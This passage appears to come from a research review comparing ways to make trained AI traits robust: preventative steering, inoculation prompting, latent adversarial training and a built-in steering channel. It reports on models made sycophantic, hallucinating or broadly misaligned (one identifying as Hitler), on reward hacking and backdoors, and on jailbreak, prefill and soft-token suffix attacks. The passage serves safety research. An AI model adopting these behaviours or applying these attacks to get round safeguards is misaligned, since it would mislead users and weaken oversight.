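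Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, had less success with steering during training when they trained three models on data that directly taught hallucination or sycophancy. Training alone raised the traits to 89–100%. Steering at the highest strength limited sycophancy to 28–76% but hallucination only to 70–95%. Some of the difference may be because Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one. Grant and colleagues also steered one layer and lowered hallucination only from 99 to 86.

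Tang and colleagues couldn't compare the two methods under the same conditions. They tested steering after training only on the original models, which had trait levels of 4–34%, so the resulting scores of under 6% don't show that it would have worked better than preventative steering on the fine-tuned models. With preventative steering, coherence stayed steady, and MMLU accuracy for any one model and trait varied by at most 2.1 points across the steering strengths they tried.

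Training on hallucination data had made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests, and the main finding is that the hallucination vector undid a good part of this. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 61% to 22%. Hallucination itself barely declined, so a vector can change a different trait more than the one it was measured for. Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects, and on the same model it raised attack success from 8% to 12%.

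### Does the protection last?

The model may have learned to show the trait only under the conditions present during training. This happens with inoculation prompting, a related method that uses a prompt instead of a vector to request the bad trait during training, then removes the prompt afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that training on one dataset made GPT-4.1 identify itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation prompting eliminated this behaviour, but putting the training prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%.

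Samyani and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, ran similar tests on models from both methods. After training on a maths task that taught sycophancy, the preventatively steered model was less sycophantic than the inoculated one when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. Models trained on obvious lies also showed less misalignment after preventative steering than after inoculation, even when the researchers restored the steering vector. In a third task, based on reward hacking, the two methods did about equally well.

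The evidence on misalignment is thin. As a commenter pointed out, it rests on eight questions, and even without protection the models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time. Sampling more answers to the same eight questions doesn't make the questions more representative. The vector also produced little misalignment in any of the models, so its failure to bring the trait back is weak evidence that the trait is gone.

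These tests change the prompt or add a vector without changing the weights. A model protected by preventative steering could still pick up the trait later from a user's fine-tuning data, when the vector is no longer applied.

A developer can use the same mechanism to install a trait by subtracting its vector during training, because the model then has to compensate for the subtraction. Samyani and colleagues increased a model's sycophancy and use of Spanish this way, though the method failed to increase misalignment after training on lies. Subtracting a bad trait's vector can also strengthen the trait when the developer meant to suppress it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, run only once per condition, in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during training raised broad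 misalignment from 24% to 51%.

### Training against internal attacks

In latent adversarial training, an attacker disturbs the model's activations while the model learns to behave well regardless. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version with two alternating steps. For a harmful request, gradient descent first finds a small disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer likely. The second step adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with δ in place:

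1. choose δ to minimise the loss on the harmful answer, keeping its length below a limit
2. change the weights to minimise the loss on the refusal, with δ added

The disturbances act on the tokens of the request at four layers. Training on ordinary chats, or penalizing departures from the original model's answers to them, limits the side effects.

The method made Llama models much harder to jailbreak. On Llama-3-8B, prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, succeeded 49% of the time against the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% after adversarial training. MMLU accuracy fell from 64% to 61%. The adversarial training also included attacks on the model's input embeddings, so the Llama-3 figures don't show how much the deeper disturbances contributed.

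Sheshadri and colleagues also found that latent adversarial training helped DPO remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, and suggested that it might solve the problem raised by Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*. But further training can bring back a backdoor that seems to be gone, as it did in the later Llama experiments, so researchers would need to check whether backdoors return after latent adversarial training too.

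Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether further training could restore dangerous knowledge that models had been trained to unlearn. Models whose internal activations were attacked during unlearning needed substantially more examples to relearn the material than models that unlearned without the attacks. This is direct evidence that training under such attacks can make a change last longer, though the change was a loss of knowledge rather than a new trait.

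Disturbing a model's activations during training helps protect a behaviour only if the training rewards that behaviour. Rivera and Africa also trained models with vectors added to their activations, but they rewarded the models for reporting the vectors, and this did not make the models better at resisting them. Sheshadri and colleagues rewarded refusal, the behaviour they wanted to protect.

### Building in a control channel

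Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, start much earlier, in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text. An ordinary model must infer from the text so far what kind of text it is continuing. If f stands for the kind of text,

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, f) × P(f | text)

where the sum runs over all kinds. Suppose a certain slang word has a probability of 2% in an encyclopedia and 20% on a forum, and the model is 90% sure that it is reading an encyclopedia. It gives the word 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A few chatty sentences might reverse its confidence, which raises the figure to 18.2%. Whoever writes the text controls P(f | text). If the model instead receives f as a separate input, that term disappears, and the word stays at 2% however chatty the text gets.

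To provide such an input, Castillo and colleagues cut web documents into segments and ran each through a sparse autoencoder built for Gemma 3 4B. They grouped the autoencoder's features into 844 units with plain descriptions. Their model, Mancelle-3B, received a list of units that were active or inactive in the segment it was about to predict. A separate encoder processed the list, and the part of the model that generates text could read the encoder's output but not change it. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they swapped in a continuation from elsewhere to give the model more reason to rely on the list than on the preceding text.

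The model normally predicts the units for its next segment. To steer it, a developer mixes in the units for a concept, which come from examples or a one-sentence description.

Castillo and colleagues tested this on 50 AxBench concepts with two attacks that add a suffix to each request. In one, another language model proposed up to eight suffixes for each concept. In the other, gradient descent optimised four "soft" tokens, vectors that need not match any real word. The table shows how much of its concept score each method kept.

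| Model and method | Kept under written suffixes | Kept under soft tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 92% | 81–91% |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 88% | 81–92% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow a concept named in the prompt | 85% | 33–42% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow a list of units in the prompt | 73% | 33–42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 26% | about half or less |
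| SmolLM3-3B, prompted | 19% | about half or less |

Size explains little of the gap, because all these models have about 3 billion parameters. Mancelle's advantage doesn't come from more pretraining either, since Qwen and SmolLM3 were trained on at least twenty times as much text. Those two models do far better on general benchmarks, but their skill may hurt their results here, because a model that follows instructions well will also follow a suffix that tells it to drop the concept.

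The choice of baseline explains much more of Mancelle's lead. Castillo and colleagues also trained Pythia, whose pretraining budget was closer to Mancelle's, on the same steered conversations. Against written suffixes, Mancelle beats prompted Qwen by 66 points but the better Pythia model by only 7. Most of the 66-point lead therefore came from comparing a model trained to hold on to a concept with models that had only been asked to mention it.

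But part of the advantage remains under stronger attacks. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning broke 21 of 47 concepts in one Pythia model and 11 of 33 in the other, but only 2 of 37 and 1 of 33 in Mancelle. Soft-token attacks widened the gap.

In a smaller experiment that controls for the data and training recipe, Castillo and colleagues built a 412-million-parameter Mancelle and an ordinary model with 399 million parameters. After the attacks, Mancelle's concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the ordinary model's best score was 0.83. Steering was also stronger in Mancelle before the attacks, so these scores reflect both how strong the steering was at the start and how well it withstood the attacks.

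All these attacks go through the text, which can't alter the list of units. Mancelle did much worse when the attacker could reach its internals. Subtracting a concept's direction from the residual stream weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as it weakened ordinary steering. When the soft-token attack could also write vectors directly into 14 layers, it removed most of the effect. In Bigelow and colleagues' terms, pretraining seems to have lowered g, the weight the model gives to opposing text, without protecting the trait against other disturbances. The developer also has to supply the concept's units for every segment. Mancelle therefore offers firmer control but, like inference-time steering, no disposition that would remain once the steering stops.

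### Is it the internal target or the training?

All four methods use gradient descent to adapt the network to an internal signal, which may be a target, a vector, an attack or a list of features. Plain steering adds a signal to a network that was never trained with it.

The signal can be learned instead of measured. Latent adversarial training, for example, finds its disturbances by gradient descent. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the vector in preventative steering with a LoRA adapter trained on examples of the unwanted trait. They froze the adapter during the main training and then discarded it. Averaged over nine experiments, one version of the adapter let the model learn the wanted traits about as well as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted ones more strongly. The confidence intervals were wide, so the adapter's advantage is uncertain,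 but a learned signal seems to work at least as well as a measured one.

Gradient training without the right signal is not enough either. Ackerman's letter-trained model hardly became more honest in free text, and Grant and colleagues' random vector left nearly all of the evil trait in place. The Pythia model that read its list of units in the prompt had the same kind of labels as Mancelle and was trained on the same steered conversations, but it still lost more than half of its concept score to soft tokens. It lacked a separate channel and pretraining that taught it to depend on one.

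A measurement may be most useful for producing training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, had a model write answers to the same question at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and rewarded each answer according to

reward = correctness + α × steering strength

where α sets how much the behaviour counts. Reinforcement learning then taught the unsteered model to favour the answers with high rewards. With α = 1 and a score of 1 for a correct answer, a correct answer at strength 0.3 earns 1.3 and a wrong one earns 0.3, so the model gains little from adopting the style at the expense of the task. The vector supplies examples of a behaviour that the model would rarely show by itself, and training puts the behaviour into the weights. Zhang and colleagues report better control than adding a behaviour score to the usual reward, for four behaviours that include brevity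 and resistance to misleading context.

The added firmness thus seems to come mainly from the gradient training, while the internal signal determines which disposition the training strengthens. If so, these dispositions should share the weaknesses of other trained ones, including the tendency to fade when later training data conflicts with them.
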